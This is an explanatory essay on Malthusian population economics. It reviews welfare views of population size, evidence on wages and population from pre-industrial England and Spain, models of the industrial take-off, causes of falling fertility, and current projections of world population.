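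Schoonbroodt and Tertilt show that the result also holds when parents enjoy having children and care about their welfare. Births are then efficient if and only if the law lets parents take as much from their children, or leave them as little, as they would choose. If it doesn't, more births could make everyone better off.

An ordinary state pension doesn't solve this, because a child's contributions go to all pensioners and its parents receive only a tiny part of them. By raising the child, the parents put more into the shared fund than they take out, the opposite of a tragedy of the commons. Schoonbroodt and Tertilt find that basing pensions on how many children someone raised can make the number of births efficient, as can birth subsidies paid for with government debt and taxes.

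### Who is worse off in a large, poor population

Suppose a valley has 100 people with an income of 1.00 each, and could instead have had 200 with 0.71 each. The second outcome seems worse, but at least half of the people in it would otherwise not exist, so it is hard to call them worse off. The same is true of most of the rats on Alexander's crowded island. The other half of the valley's people have a complaint if they would have existed either way, because they would have been richer. The first child in the earlier family example has this complaint, because it would have had 38 units without a sibling and has 17.3 with one.

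Two traditional views compare the valleys regardless of who would have existed in them. Golosov and colleagues trace the view that compares average welfare to John Stuart Mill, and the view that compares total welfare to Jeremy Bentham.

The average view prefers the valley with 100 people. It fits what most people mean when they call a Malthusian society poor, which is that life there is hard for a typical person. But it counts the arrival of the landless workers as a loss, even though everyone already there gained, as the landowners' income rose from 1.00 to 1.06, and the newcomers may well have had lives worth living.

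The total view counts the newcomers' welfare, so its assessment of the valleys depends on the income at which a life becomes worth living. Suppose, for simplicity, that each person's welfare is their income minus that level. If the level is 0.25, the smaller population has a total welfare of 75 and the larger one 91. If it is 0.50, the totals are 50 and 41. The larger population has the higher total whenever the level is below about 0.41. The familiar objection to the total view is that it leads to the Repugnant Conclusion.

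A compromise is to add someone to the population only if their welfare would exceed a critical level above zero. This avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but, as Golosov and colleagues point out, also implies that some lives worth living should be prevented.

These are serious views about which population is better, but we can't use either to tell whether people failed to cooperate. In Lucas's two economies, if a life becomes worth living at 0.25, the 400 hunter-gatherers have a total welfare of 100 and the 100 farmers have 75. On the total view, the hunter-gatherers' outcome is therefore better, although every one of them would have gained from an agreement to have fewer children. If we used the average view to identify failures of cooperation, we would make the opposite mistake and count any fall in income per head as a failure, even if nobody alive would have wanted to prevent it.

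### A test for collective action failure

A better test is whether an agreement among everyone alive when the choice is made would leave each of them better off. The agreement may include payments from those who gain to compensate those who lose. People's concern for their children counts, since it affects how well off they are.

Crowding on private land is not a tragedy of the commons, because landowners would lose more from fewer births than workers would gain. Crowding on open land is one if the people alive feel its effects or care about children who will. Pollution is one for the same reason. A society of childless savers also faces a tragedy of the commons, though its members need an agreement to have more children.

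The test is limited because it leaves out people who don't yet exist. Parents who care nothing for their children's future might all reject an agreement that would have spared those children poverty. That is a good reason to criticize the parents, but it isn't a failure to cooperate, since they got what they wanted.

Applying the test to Hardin's welfare state means estimating the burden a child places on strangers through schooling, medical care and pollution, and the benefit the same child later brings them through taxes, pension contributions and ideas. If the burden is larger than the benefit, his argument holds and parents have too many children, but if it is smaller, they have too few.

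## Evidence from pre-industrial economies

A society was Malthusian to the extent that population growth lowered its incomes and higher incomes made its population grow. Economists have looked for both effects in societies before 1800 by comparing countries, following wages and population in England over six centuries, and studying places that suddenly lost many of their people.

### Comparing countries

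If the Malthusian model is right, a country with better land or technology should have had more people per square kilometre, but not richer ones. Ashraf and Galor tested this for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. They took their population figures from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas and their income figures from Angus Maddison. They measured land productivity by combining the share of a country's land that is arable with an index of how well its soil and temperatures suit farming.

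Technology is harder to measure, so as a proxy they used the number of years since most people in the territory had taken up farming. Following Jared Diamond, they argue that early farmers could feed people who did other work, and that these people developed writing, science and states. Countries that took up farming earlier did have better transport and communications by the year 1000.

The results in the table are elasticities. An elasticity of 0.5 means that when one variable is 1 per cent higher, the other is 0.5 per cent higher. The estimates compare countries on the same continent and adjust for latitude and access to coasts and rivers.

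| | Year 1 | Year 1000 | Year 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Population density, all countries (128 to 147)** | | | |
| Years since farming began | 1.93 | 1.48 | 1.09 |
| Land productivity | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| **Population density, countries with income figures (26 to 31)** | | | |
| Years since farming began | 1.01 | 0.83 | 1.34 |
| Land productivity | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| **Income per head, same countries (26 to 31)** | | | |
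| Years since farming began | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Land productivity | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.04 |

Among the 31 countries with income data for 1500, a country that had farmed twice as long as another had about two and a half times as many people per square kilometre but only about 12 per cent more income per head. All the estimates for population density are statistically distinguishable from zero, while none of those for income are.

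Early farming and dense population might share a cause. For example, people in some places may have been more skilled, and so started farming earlier and later supported more people. To address this, Ashraf and Galor used an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only through the suspected cause. Their instrument was the number of domesticable wild plant and animal species that lived in a region in prehistory. These species helped people start farming early. Ashraf and Galor argue that once farmers had carried the domesticated varieties to other regions, the location of the wild ancestors no longer affected population.

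Ashraf and Galor used each country's number of species to predict when it took up farming, and found that the predicted dates explained population density. For the 96 countries with species data, the elasticity of population density in 1500 rose from 1.39 with the actual dates to 2.08 with the predicted ones. They attribute the increase to errors in the actual dates, which would have pulled the first estimate towards zero.

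Too few countries have both kinds of data to do the same for income, so the evidence that technology left income unchanged is weaker than the evidence that it raised population. It is also imprecise, because with only 31 countries, the elasticity for 1500, estimated at 0.16, could plausibly be anything from about −0.1 to 0.4. At the top of this range, a country that had farmed for twice as long would have been about a third richer. That difference would not be negligible, though it would still be much smaller than the difference in density.

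Wu suspects that Maddison's early income estimates "might be contaminated with a Malthusian presumption". If Maddison assumed that early societies were all about equally poor, it would be circular to use his figures as evidence that they were. Ashraf and Galor reply that his income estimates differ between countries, and that most of them change between 1000 and 1500, which they would not if he had assumed stagnation. When they gave less weight to countries with identical income figures, the elasticities stayed small.

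This is a fair answer to the charge of bias, but it doesn't make the figures accurate. According to later research that Wu cites, output per head doubled in England between 1270 and 1700 and almost tripled in the Netherlands between 1000 and 1500, while it stagnated or declined in Italy and Spain.

The population figures may also be unreliable. Guinnane argues in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* that, for most countries, figures for years before 1500 are little more than guesses. In their atlas, McEvedy and Jones often inferred a country's population from their view of its economy. If this led them to give advanced societies large populations, their assumption created some of the link between technology and density. Ashraf and Galor note that the atlas's world and regional totals resemble those of other researchers, and they got similar results with Maddison's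 population estimates. But a regional total can be about right even if the figures for individual countries are wrong.

Even perfect figures would not show that higher incomes led to more births or fewer deaths, because people also move to where the land is good. In *How Tight are Malthusian Constraints?*, Johnson and Vollrath (2017) model farm workers as moving between the districts of a province until wages are equal. The productive districts end up more crowded but no richer, even though family sizes haven't changed. Migration between distant countries was much harder, so it probably doesn't explain the whole pattern in Ashraf and Galor's data. But their comparison can't separate the effect of migration from that of births and deaths, or show how long the population took to respond.

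### Wages and population in England

England has unusually long records of wages and population. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson used them in *When Did Growth Begin?* (2025) to follow the economy decade by decade from 1250 to 1870. They measured wages by the daily pay of unskilled building workers, adjusted for prices. They based their population estimates before 1540 on manorial records and tithing payments from individual villages.

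From 1250 to 1300, the population grew and wages fell. Repeated plagues then helped to halve the population by 1450, and wages rose steeply. By 1600, the population had recovered and wages had fallen again. In the 1630s, both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had improved in the meantime, the same number of people would have earned more.

Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity did not grow before 1600, then grew by 2 per cent a decade between 1600 and 1800. During the seventeenth century, wages began to exceed their levels in earlier centuries when the population was the same size. The starting date is uncertain. In a simpler version of their model, the probability that growth began before 1640 is only 60 per cent.

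Productivity rose between 1730 and 1800, but real wages fell slightly, which Bouscasse and colleagues attribute to rapid population growth. Wages alone are therefore a poor measure of productivity growth in this period.

Researchers have reached different conclusions about England. Gregory Clark estimated productivity from wages, rents and returns on capital, and found that it was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Stephen Broadberry and his colleagues estimated slow but steady growth in output per head from 1270 onwards.

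Bouscasse and colleagues also assume that employers paid workers the value of what they added to output, which is questionable for a society with serfs. They chose builders partly because builders were relatively free to refuse a job. If employers gradually lost the power to underpay people, wages would have risen, and the rise would look like productivity growth. Bouscasse and colleagues expect this error to be small if the change was slow.

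### How slowly population recovered

The strength of the feedback depends on how far wages fall when the population grows, and on how much faster the population grows when incomes rise. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated the first effect from the Black Death, the plague that reached England in 1348. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s, they found that wages rose by about 0.7 per cent for every 1 per cent fall in population. Population responded much more weakly to income. They estimate that a doubling of real income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade.

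Suppose a plague leaves the population slightly below its steady state. Higher wages then make the population grow faster, but on the lower estimate it makes up only about 2 per cent of the remaining shortfall each decade, so it takes 354 years to recover half of the loss. On the higher estimate, it makes up about 6 per cent each decade, and this half-life is 116 years.

Two earlier studies of England, both using data from 1540 onward, differ just as widely. Ronald Lee and Michael Anderson (2002) found a half-life of 107 years, and Nicholas Crafts and Terence Mills (2009) found one of 431 years. The last column of the table shows how much of a loss would remain after 500 years at each half-life if nothing else happened.

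| Estimate | Half-life | Still missing after 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Anderson | 107 years | 4% |
| Bouscasse and colleagues, days worked vary | 116 years | 5% |
| Bouscasse and colleagues, days worked constant | 354 years | 38% |
| Crafts and Mills | 431 years | 45% |

The two estimates from Bouscasse and colleagues differ because it is unclear how many days a year people worked. Daily wages rose by 161 per cent between 1270 and 1440, but Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate that people worked far fewer days after the Black Death. If so, yearly incomes rose by only 70 per cent. The population must then have responded more strongly to income, since a smaller rise produced the same population growth.

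Other historians dispute how much the working year changed, and the evidence that higher incomes increased population growth depends on it. If days worked varied as Humphries and Weisdorf estimate, the effect is small but clearly above zero. If days worked were constant, the wage and population data alone can't rule out that income had no effect.

All four estimates imply a much slower recovery than Ashraf and Galor's model, in which doubling income doubles the size of the next generation. In England, doubling income made the population only about 9 to 19 per cent larger after thirty years than it would otherwise have been. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest that births and deaths may not have been very sensitive to modest changes in income, and that richer parents may have spent more on each child instead of having more children.

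When population growth responds this weakly to income, incomes can stay well above subsistence if productivity keeps growing. Bouscasse and colleagues calculate, using the stronger of their two estimates of the response, that productivity growth of 3 per cent a decade eventually doubles the wage and growth of 6 per cent quadruples it. Their formula implies that even 1 per cent a decade would raise the wage by about 25 per cent, compared with less than 5 per cent in Voigtländer and Voth's model. So economists who accept the Malthusian model can still disagree about whether slow progress made people noticeably richer.

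England may not be typical either. Johnson and Vollrath used the rural population and potential crop yields of 32,862 districts to estimate how strongly farm output depends on land in different parts of the world. They inferred that output depends less on land where farmers crowd more into the best districts. If other inputs keep pace with labour, their estimates imply that doubling the number of farm workers lowers output per worker by about 17 or 18 per cent in Europe, but by only 7 per cent in tropical Africa.

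The main data are from the year 2000, though rural populations for 1900 gave similar results. If the dependence on land was also this weak in tropical Africa before 1800, population growth lowered incomes less there than in Europe. The feedback would then have been even slower than in Europe, unless births and deaths responded more strongly to income.

### The Black Death and the expulsion of the Moriscos

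Wages and population normally affect each other, so it is hard to tell which change caused which. But when many people die or leave for reasons that have little to do with wages, the loss is probably the cause of any change in wages just afterwards.

The Black Death is the largest such case in the English records. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it reduced the population by 32 per cent. At the rate they measured, this would raise wages by about 30 per cent. They used wages from the 1360s because in 1351 Parliament had tried to keep pay at its old level with the Statute of Labourers.

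The plague is less useful for measuring how the population recovered, because it kept coming back. According to Bouscasse and colleagues, disease and other causes unrelated to wages held the English population down until about 1500. The slow recovery therefore doesn't prove that population growth responded weakly to higher wages. Their model has to separate a weak response from the effect of new deaths, which is harder than measuring the jump in wages after a single disaster.

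In 1609, the Spanish crown began to expel the Moriscos (Muslims who had converted to Christianity, mostly by force, and their descendants). About 120,000 had to leave the kingdom of Valencia. Chaney and Hornbeck (2016), in *Economic dynamics in the Malthusian era*, studied the districts where they had lived. Total output fell after the expulsion, but output per head rose, as the model predicts when fewer people share the same land.

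The model also predicts that these districts would lose their advantage as their population recovered. Chaney and Hornbeck found that this return to normal was delayed up to 1786, 177 years after the expulsion. The English estimates make such a delay unsurprising. With a half-life of 116 years, about a third of the shortfall would remain after 177 years, and with a half-life of 354 years, about 70 per cent would remain.

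However, Chaney and Hornbeck suggest that extractive institutions and cultural differences may also have delayed the population's recovery. If landlords took most of the extra output, the new settlers were no better off and had no reason to have larger families. The population would then have recovered slowly even if people responded strongly to the income they kept.

*Une perspective malthusienne du repeuplement après l'expulsion des Morisques d'Espagne, 1610-1800* (Marco-Gracia and Guerrouche, 2020) provides more direct evidence about families. It uses parish registers to reconstruct families in five villages that Christians resettled after the expulsion of the Moriscos, and in three neighbouring villages where no Moriscos had lived. People in the resettled villages married younger, fewer stayed single, and couples had more children. Malthus's preventive checks had weakened, as he would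 have expected in a place with few people and plenty of land.

But wills from the resettled villages show that people there were poorer than their neighbours, and more of them moved away. Higher incomes therefore may not explain why they had more children. Perhaps the chance to take over a vacant farm mattered more for marriage than income did. Eight villages are also too few to represent all of Spain.

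### Whether prosperity could last for centuries

The historian Bret Devereaux argues on his blog, ACOUP, that population usually grew too slowly to cancel the gains from good government. Before it could, an invasion or a plague reduced the population, or a new technique allowed the land to feed more people. He is responding to readers who think a well-run ancient society would soon have had a larger population that was just as miserable. He accepts that population pressure sometimes lowered wages and that the Black Death raised them.

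He supports this by noting that world population has grown more or less continuously since farming began and has never settled at a ceiling. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model also predicts continuous growth if technology keeps improving. The relevant evidence is how far above subsistence people lived while the population was growing.

The English estimates support him on this point. Suppose a government raises incomes by building roads and keeping the peace. More than half of the gain is left after a century if its half-life is 116 years, and after three centuries if its half-life is 354 years. Most governments don't last that long, so it would be a mistake to dismiss their achievements because the population would eventually have caught up.

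Over several thousand years, however, a half-life of 431 years is short. Almost all of the benefit of a one-off improvement in 3000 BC would have disappeared long before the Romans. Wu notes that income and population growth are poorly correlated in the English data, but many economists still believe that Malthus was right about the long run, arguing that a weak force can eventually dominate if it persists.

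Bouscasse and colleagues argue that the Malthusian model is compatible with golden ages such as ancient Rome, Song China and the Dutch Republic, which critics including Persson have often cited against it. In their model, a few centuries of modest productivity growth can make wages several times higher than at other times. Wages fall back once productivity stops growing, but this also takes centuries. If wages adjust this slowly, however, we can infer little from the model about living standards in any particular century.

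Devereaux also objects that food isn't the only thing that makes life better. He compares two societies in which everyone eats 3,000 calories a day. In one, people live under terracotta roofs, own good pottery and get clean water from an aqueduct. In the other, they live in mud huts without pottery and fetch water from a well. A simple Malthusian analysis treats these societies as equally well off. He thinks late medieval peasants often owned more than Roman ones, even if their wages bought no more grain.

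Wu's two-sector model of bread and flowers turns this into a general theory. One good is a luxury compared with another if it adds more to people's well-being relative to its effect on population growth. Beef is a luxury compared with potatoes, for instance, but not compared with diamonds. In this theory, Rome was rich because its courts and markets helped manufacturing more than farming. Romans had more comforts for each unit of food, and population growth didn't take them away.

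The same theory explains why some improvements made people poorer. Early farmers had less leisure, a less varied diet and more frequent famines than the hunter-gatherers before them. According to Wu, this is because agriculture increased the supply of food much more than the supply of other things. He thinks the potato had the same effect in Ireland in the late eighteenth century.

Tastes, as well as technology, affect living standards. If people start to spend more on display and less on food, the population gradually shrinks until those who remain have enough food to replace themselves, along with more luxuries. Wu therefore calls luxury "socially free" for the survivors, although other people die or are never born as a result.

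Wu attributes the long stagnation in living standards to migrants mostly spreading techniques for producing food. This is a kind of selection that acts on techniques and customs instead of genes. His simulations show only that it could have prevented growth. Showing that it did would require measuring how quickly each kind of technique spread. In related work, Wu and three colleagues question whether living standards stagnated at all.

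Ashraf and Galor's data can't settle this. They also tried a direct index of technology, but it combines farming with industry, transport and communications, so it can't separate the opposite effects that Wu's theory predicts for food and luxuries. Their results for income are also very imprecise. For the year 1, the estimated elasticity is 0.68, with a plausible range from below zero to more than 1.5.

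Slow feedback and Wu's theory can both explain why Rome was rich, but they imply different population histories. If Romans were rich because population growth lagged behind productivity, their numbers should have kept growing throughout the prosperous centuries. Living standards should have declined once productivity stopped improving, even if the courts and markets still worked. In Wu's theory, the population could have been stable all along, and prosperity could have lasted as long as the courts and markets did. Choosing between them would require reliable population figures for the Roman world, but for most countries that early we have only what Guinnane calls guesses.

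## How industrial growth and falling birth rates ended the pattern

Malthusian feedback occurs when population growth lowers incomes and higher incomes make the population grow. In England, the first link weakened during the Industrial Revolution, when the population grew quickly but output grew faster. The second broke several decades later, when people had fewer children although they were richer than ever. Either change could have happened without the other, though accounts of the period often treat them as one event.

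### Output and births in England

The table shows approximate yearly births and deaths per thousand people. The rates for the 1750s and 1810s come from E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield's reconstruction from English parish registers, and the later ones from civil registration in England and Wales. The figures for output per hour worked come from Hansen and Prescott's *Malthus to Solow* (1998). They cover the whole United Kingdom, are in 1985 dollars, and are for the nearest year reported.

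| | Births | Deaths | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1750s | 34 | 26 | 0.8 |
| 1810s | 40 | 25 | 1.2 |
| 1870s | 35 | 21 | 2.2 |
| 1911–13 | 24 | 14 | 3.6 |

By 1870, an hour's work produced about two and a half times as much as in 1780, yet the birth rate was no lower than in the 1750s. The lasting fall in births began only in the late 1870s.

Until then, the population still responded to income much as Malthus described. England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. Bouscasse and colleagues simulated this period using their estimate of how strongly population growth had responded to income since the Middle Ages. This response explains most of the increase if people worked more days a year over time, so that yearly incomes rose even while daily wages did not.

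The effect of population growth on wages changed. At the rate that Bouscasse and colleagues measured after the Black Death, tripling the population should have cut wages by more than half. Instead, real wages fell only slightly between 1730 and 1800, and then rose sharply.

### Production that needs little land

Hansen and Prescott explain this with a model in which people can produce the same good on family farms, which use land, labour and capital, or in factories, which use only labour and capital. Both become more productive over time, but factories start out so unproductive that nobody builds one.

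A simplified version, without capital, shows how factories can stop population growth from lowering incomes. It starts from the earlier farming example, in which 100 workers each earn 1 and have one child, and a worker who earns twice as much has twice as many children. A factory worker could at first produce only 0.5, but this amount grows by 50% each generation. Farm workers share the harvest equally and move to a factory whenever factory work pays more.

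| Generation | Output of a factory worker | All workers | Workers on farms | Income of each worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Second | 0.75 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Third | 1.13 | 100 | 79 | 1.13 |
| Fourth | 1.69 | 113 | 35 | 1.69 |
| Fifth | 2.53 | 190 | 16 | 2.53 |

For two generations, factories make no difference. Once they pay more than farms, workers leave the land until farm incomes match factory pay. From then on, extra workers can take factory jobs without making anyone poorer, even though families still grow with income. If all 190 workers in the last row had to farm, each would earn 0.73.

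In Hansen and Prescott's full model, land's share of farm output is 30 per cent. Farm productivity rises by about 3 per cent in each 35-year generation and factory productivity by about 52 per cent. Within three generations of the first factory, less than 1 per cent of labour and capital remains on farms. Income per head eventually doubles about every 35 years, regardless of how fast the population grows.

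"Malthus to Solow" calls the transition inevitable, but that follows from its assumption that factory technology improves at the same pace whether or not anyone uses it. Under that assumption, the technology must eventually become profitable. The model shows why a technology that doesn't need land would end Malthusian stagnation, but it doesn't explain why people invented one.

There is evidence that land did become less important. Hansen and Prescott report that American farmland was worth 88 per cent of a year's national output in 1870, 20 per cent in 1950 and 9 per cent in 1990.

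Bouscasse and colleagues used land rents to estimate how much production in England depended on land. The workforce and the capital stock grew enormously after 1760. If production had still depended on land as heavily as before, competition for land should have pushed rents up steeply, but they rose only modestly. From this, the researchers estimate that a 1 per cent increase in land would have raised output by 0.54 per cent in 1760 and by only 0.29 per cent in 1860.

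They attribute this mainly to coal. Before people burned coal on a large scale, most energy came from the land, as firewood, fodder for draught animals or food for workers. These three sources supplied 88 per cent of the energy used in England and Wales in 1560 and less than 7 per cent in 1850. Coal supplied 92 per cent in 1850, when total energy use was more than ten times its 1700 level.

The starting date of 1760 is partly a result of the method. Data on the capital stock begin only in that year, so Bouscasse and colleagues assume that the importance of land was constant before then. But according to figures they reproduce, coal already supplied half of all energy in 1700, so the change may have begun earlier.

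Whether land became less important or technology improved faster is also partly a matter of definition. Bouscasse and colleagues need productivity growth of 16 per cent a decade to explain English wages after 1800 if they hold the importance of land constant, but only 5 per cent if they let it fall. The distinction still matters for the Malthusian feedback, because faster productivity growth can outweigh the damage that a growing population does to wages, but only a smaller role for land reduces that damage.

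Hansen and Prescott's model in effect lets factories produce food, but growing food takes land. Lucas raises this problem, remarking that "Someone has to dig potatoes, after all", and answers that England could specialize in skilled work and import food. But imported food also takes land, so trade let England partly escape the limits of its own land but could not do the same for the world as a whole.

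### Whether more people produce more ideas

Extra people leave less land for each person, but they may also think of better ways to use it. One person's idea can help everyone without being used up, whereas a field divided among more people gives each of them less.

Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, combines the two effects. Output of goods depends on technology *A*, the number of workers *L* and a fixed amount of land. Doubling technology doubles output, while doubling the number of workers raises it by a factor of 2<sup>β</sup>, where β (beta) is less than 1 because land is scarce. The number of new ideas in each period is

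δ*L*<sub>A</sub><sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>φ</sup>

Here *L*<sub>A</sub> is the number of people looking for ideas, and δ (delta) is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is less than 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ (phi), which is less than 1, measures how much existing ideas help people find new ones.

In the long run, 1 per cent more population growth raises the growth of technology by λ/(1 − φ) per cent. Crowding on the land takes away 1 − β per cent. Income per head can therefore keep growing only if

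λ/(1 − φ) > 1 − β

Jones sets λ at 0.75, φ at 0.5 and β at two thirds. The left side is then 1.5 and the right side 0.33. If population grows by 1 per cent a year, income per head eventually grows by about 1.17 per cent a year.

If the inequality is reversed, people still discover new ideas and the population still grows, but income returns to subsistence. Income stays above subsistence only if the larger population produces ideas fast enough to outweigh the crowding it causes.

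When Jones ran the model from 25,000 BC, it produced thousands of years of stagnation followed by rapid growth. He then let the share of output paid to inventors vary so that the model would match the historical population. In this version, people in the twentieth century discovered about 110,000 times as many ideas a year as people before 10,000 BC. He attributes a factor of 108 to the larger population, 4 to the help researchers got from earlier discoveries, and 245 to better rewards for inventors. Without the twentieth-century improvement in rewards, the model's take-off comes more than 300 years later.

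The factor of 245 deserves little confidence. Jones inferred past rewards for invention by finding the values that made the model fit world population figures, and the early figures are mostly guesses. Anything else that helped people invent, such as printing or the scientific method, would show up in the model as better rewards.

In a related model that Oded Galor and David Weil published in 2000, a larger population also speeds up technical progress. Faster progress makes education more valuable, because educated people cope better with new technology. At first, parents spend their higher incomes mostly on having more children. Once population growth has made progress fast enough, they educate their children and have fewer of them.

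### How a child's cost can remove the effect of income

In Ashraf and Galor's model, raising a child takes a fixed amount of goods, ρ, so births rise in proportion to income. But children also take time, and a parent gives up whatever she would have earned in the hours she spends looking after them.

Suppose that a child takes no goods, only a share τ (tau) of the parent's working time. If she earns *y* when she works full time, each child costs her τ*y*, and her budget becomes

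*c* + τ*yn* = *y*

Her preferences are the same as before, so she still spends the share γ of her potential income on children. Therefore τ*yn* = γ*y*, and

*n* = γ/τ

The number of children a parent has does not depend on her income. A richer parent can afford more children, but each child costs her more in lost earnings, and with these preferences the two effects cancel exactly. If γ and τ are both 0.25, she has one child whether she earns 1 or 100.

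Real children take both goods and time. If a child costs ρ + τ*y*, the number of children is

*n* = γ*y*/(ρ + τ*y*)

When income is low, the cost of goods dominates and births rise with income, as Malthus expected, but at high incomes *n* levels off just below γ/τ. Births can therefore respond strongly to income in a poor society and hardly at all in a rich one, even if parents' preferences are the same.

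This explains why births might stop rising, but not why they fell. The economist Gary Becker suggested in 1960 that richer parents may want to spend more on each child instead of having more children. Suppose that parents also spend a share *e* of their time on each child's education. Then

*n* = γ/(τ + *e*)

With γ at 0.25, τ at 0.125 and no education, each parent has two children, and the population doubles every generation. If education takes another 0.125 of the parent's time per child, each parent has one child, and the population stays constant.

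In a later paper, Lucas has parents choose how much schooling to give their children as well as how many to have. On a path of steady growth, both stay constant however rich people become. Whether the population grows or shrinks depends on how much parents value their children's future, how much schooling helps those children learn from others later, and how strongly parents simply want more children.

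Lucas also shows that economic growth alone needn't reduce family size. In one version of his model, rural workers move to the city and become servants. Their wages rise as their employers get richer, but they can't pay for schooling and raising children still takes only goods, so they have more and more children. In another version, rural parents can pay for the schooling that makes their children full members of the urban economy, and the population that depends on the land dwindles. He thinks both can happen at once, even in the same family.

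The time needed to raise children removes the feedback from income to population growth, but it doesn't raise incomes. If parents still have more than one child each, the population keeps growing however poor people become, and incomes fall unless technology keeps up.

### What made parents want fewer children

Growth theorists most often explain the fall in birth rates by rising returns to schooling. Hoyt Bleakley and Fabian Lange tested this explanation in 2009 using the campaign against hookworm in the American South around 1910. Hookworm rarely killed children, but it made them tired and slow to learn, so curing it made schooling more worthwhile. School attendance rose more and births fell more in the worst-affected areas than elsewhere.

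The explanation fits England less well. Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins studied English families between 1780 and 1880, when most couples did little to control births and family size depended largely on luck. Children from large families did about as well in education and occupation as children from small ones. This suggests that parents who had fewer children to give each a better start gained little by doing so.

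Falling child mortality is another possible explanation for falling birth rates, since parents who expect most of their children to survive need fewer births to reach a given family size. But in the models above, lower mortality means parents use fewer resources per surviving child, so they should end up with more surviving children. Matthias Doepke examined several versions of the mortality argument in 2005, including one in which parents have extra children as insurance against deaths. He concluded that lower mortality could reduce births but couldn't explain the large fall in the number of surviving children.

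Women's wages affect birth rates because mothers have usually done most of the work of raising children. In the late nineteenth century, cheap foreign grain led Swedish farmers to switch from grain to butter. Men did most of the work in the grain fields and women did most of it in the dairies, so women's wages rose relative to men's for reasons unrelated to family size. Paul Schultz estimated in 1985 that this rise in women's relative wages explains about a quarter of the fall in Swedish fertility between 1860 and 1910.

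In an experiment that began in 1977, health workers brought contraceptives to women's homes in about half of the villages in Matlab, a rural district of Bangladesh. Shareen Joshi and Schultz found that fertility in these villages became about 15 per cent lower than in the others. That effect is too small to account for a fall from six births per woman to two. Modern contraceptives also cannot explain why English births fell in the 1870s.

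Some evidence that social norms affect birth rates comes from Brazilian soap operas, which mostly showed small families. The Globo network, which broadcast them, reached different parts of Brazil in different years. Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea (2012) found that women had fewer children once they could watch it. Norms may also explain why births began to fall in France about a century earlier than in England, although France was less industrial.

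The studies show that each of these causes except child mortality can lower the number of children people raise. Each study examines one change in one place, so they don't show which cause mattered most. Several probably worked together. For instance, schooling takes children out of work, which makes them more expensive to raise, and couples who want fewer children have more use for contraception.

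### Fertility today

Women now have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990, according to United Nations figures cited in IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*. In more than half of all countries, the average is below 2.1, the level usually estimated to keep a population stable. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the probability that world population peaks this century at 80 per cent, up from about 30 per cent a decade earlier. Its central projection is a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

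The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think this is too high. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* summarizes their 2026 paper. They argue that the United Nations has not yet accounted for recent declines in countries such as Egypt and Mexico, and they estimate that world fertility in 2026 is at most 2.19. They put the level needed for a stable world population at 2.20 instead of 2.1, because mortality and the ratio of boys to girls vary between countries. They admit that the gap between 2.19 and 2.20 is within the margin of error. If current trends continue, they expect population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056.

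Low fertility is no longer confined to rich countries. For 2025, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick report 0.87 births per woman in Thailand, 1.01 in Colombia, 1.35 in Iran and 1.51 in Mexico. They considered housing costs, economic uncertainty, government policy, norms and smartphones, and found that none was enough to explain the decline. Such low rates may or may not last, but there are now few places where higher income leads to more births.

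### Which change lasting growth required

As the basic model implies, either change can be enough for lasting growth if technology keeps improving. In an economy that still depends on land, technology must also improve faster than the population grows. If neither change happens, population growth eventually catches up with any constant rate of technical progress.

In England, the birth rate clearly didn't have to fall for growth to begin. How far growth could have continued without that fall is less certain, because land still mattered, though less than before. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that if productivity had grown by 6 per cent a decade and births had kept responding to income as they did in 1860, wages would eventually have levelled off at more than five times their 1860 level.

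Their equations also imply that the population would by then be growing by about 2.7 per cent a year. At that rate, 20 million people become about 70 billion in three centuries. Land's smaller role in production was enough to keep incomes rising for a century or two, but population growth has to stop eventually on a finite planet, and lower birth rates are a much better way to stop it than higher death rates.

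Lucas puts more weight on births. He argues in his 2004 essay that technology had improved for millennia, but that these improvements stopped producing larger populations only after 1800. He points to Africa, where population growth absorbed almost all the increase in production between 1960 and the early 2000s. Yet his own figures for the whole world support Hansen and Prescott. Between 1960 and 2000, income per head grew by 2.3 per cent a year even though world population grew by 1.7 per cent a year and doubled.

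Economists also disagree about whether falling births help growth continue. In Jones's model, a constant population doesn't produce ideas fast enough to keep income growing at a constant percentage rate. Incomes still rise without limit, but the percentage rate declines. In Lucas's later model, people become more productive by learning from those they meet, and growth depends on how well schooling prepares them to learn and how long they work. A stable population could then keep getting richer at the same rate indefinitely.

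## Whether inherited differences in fertility could bring it back

In more than half of all countries, women now have too few children to replace the population. Some biologists and economists expect average fertility to rise again. If children partly inherit their parents' fertility, through genes or upbringing, people from large families will make up a growing share of each generation and raise the average.

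Suppose that 80 women have one child each and 20 women have four, so the average is 1.6. Half of the children are daughters, 40 from small families and 40 from large ones. If every daughter has as many children as her mother did, the average rises to 2.5 in the next generation and 3.4 in the one after. The number of women falls from 100 to 80, then rises to 100 and then 170. In reality, daughters' family sizes are much less similar to their mothers', so the argument depends on how strong the resemblance is.

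### Hardin's argument about conscience

Hardin used this reasoning against voluntary restraint. As Jason Collins explains in *Population and the tragedy of the commons* (2011), Hardin thought appeals to conscience were useless because people who ignored them would have more children and come to dominate the population. The restrained sect of rats on Alexander's island disappears for the same reason. Hardin recommended coercion instead, which avoids the problem by preventing the large families that selection would favour.

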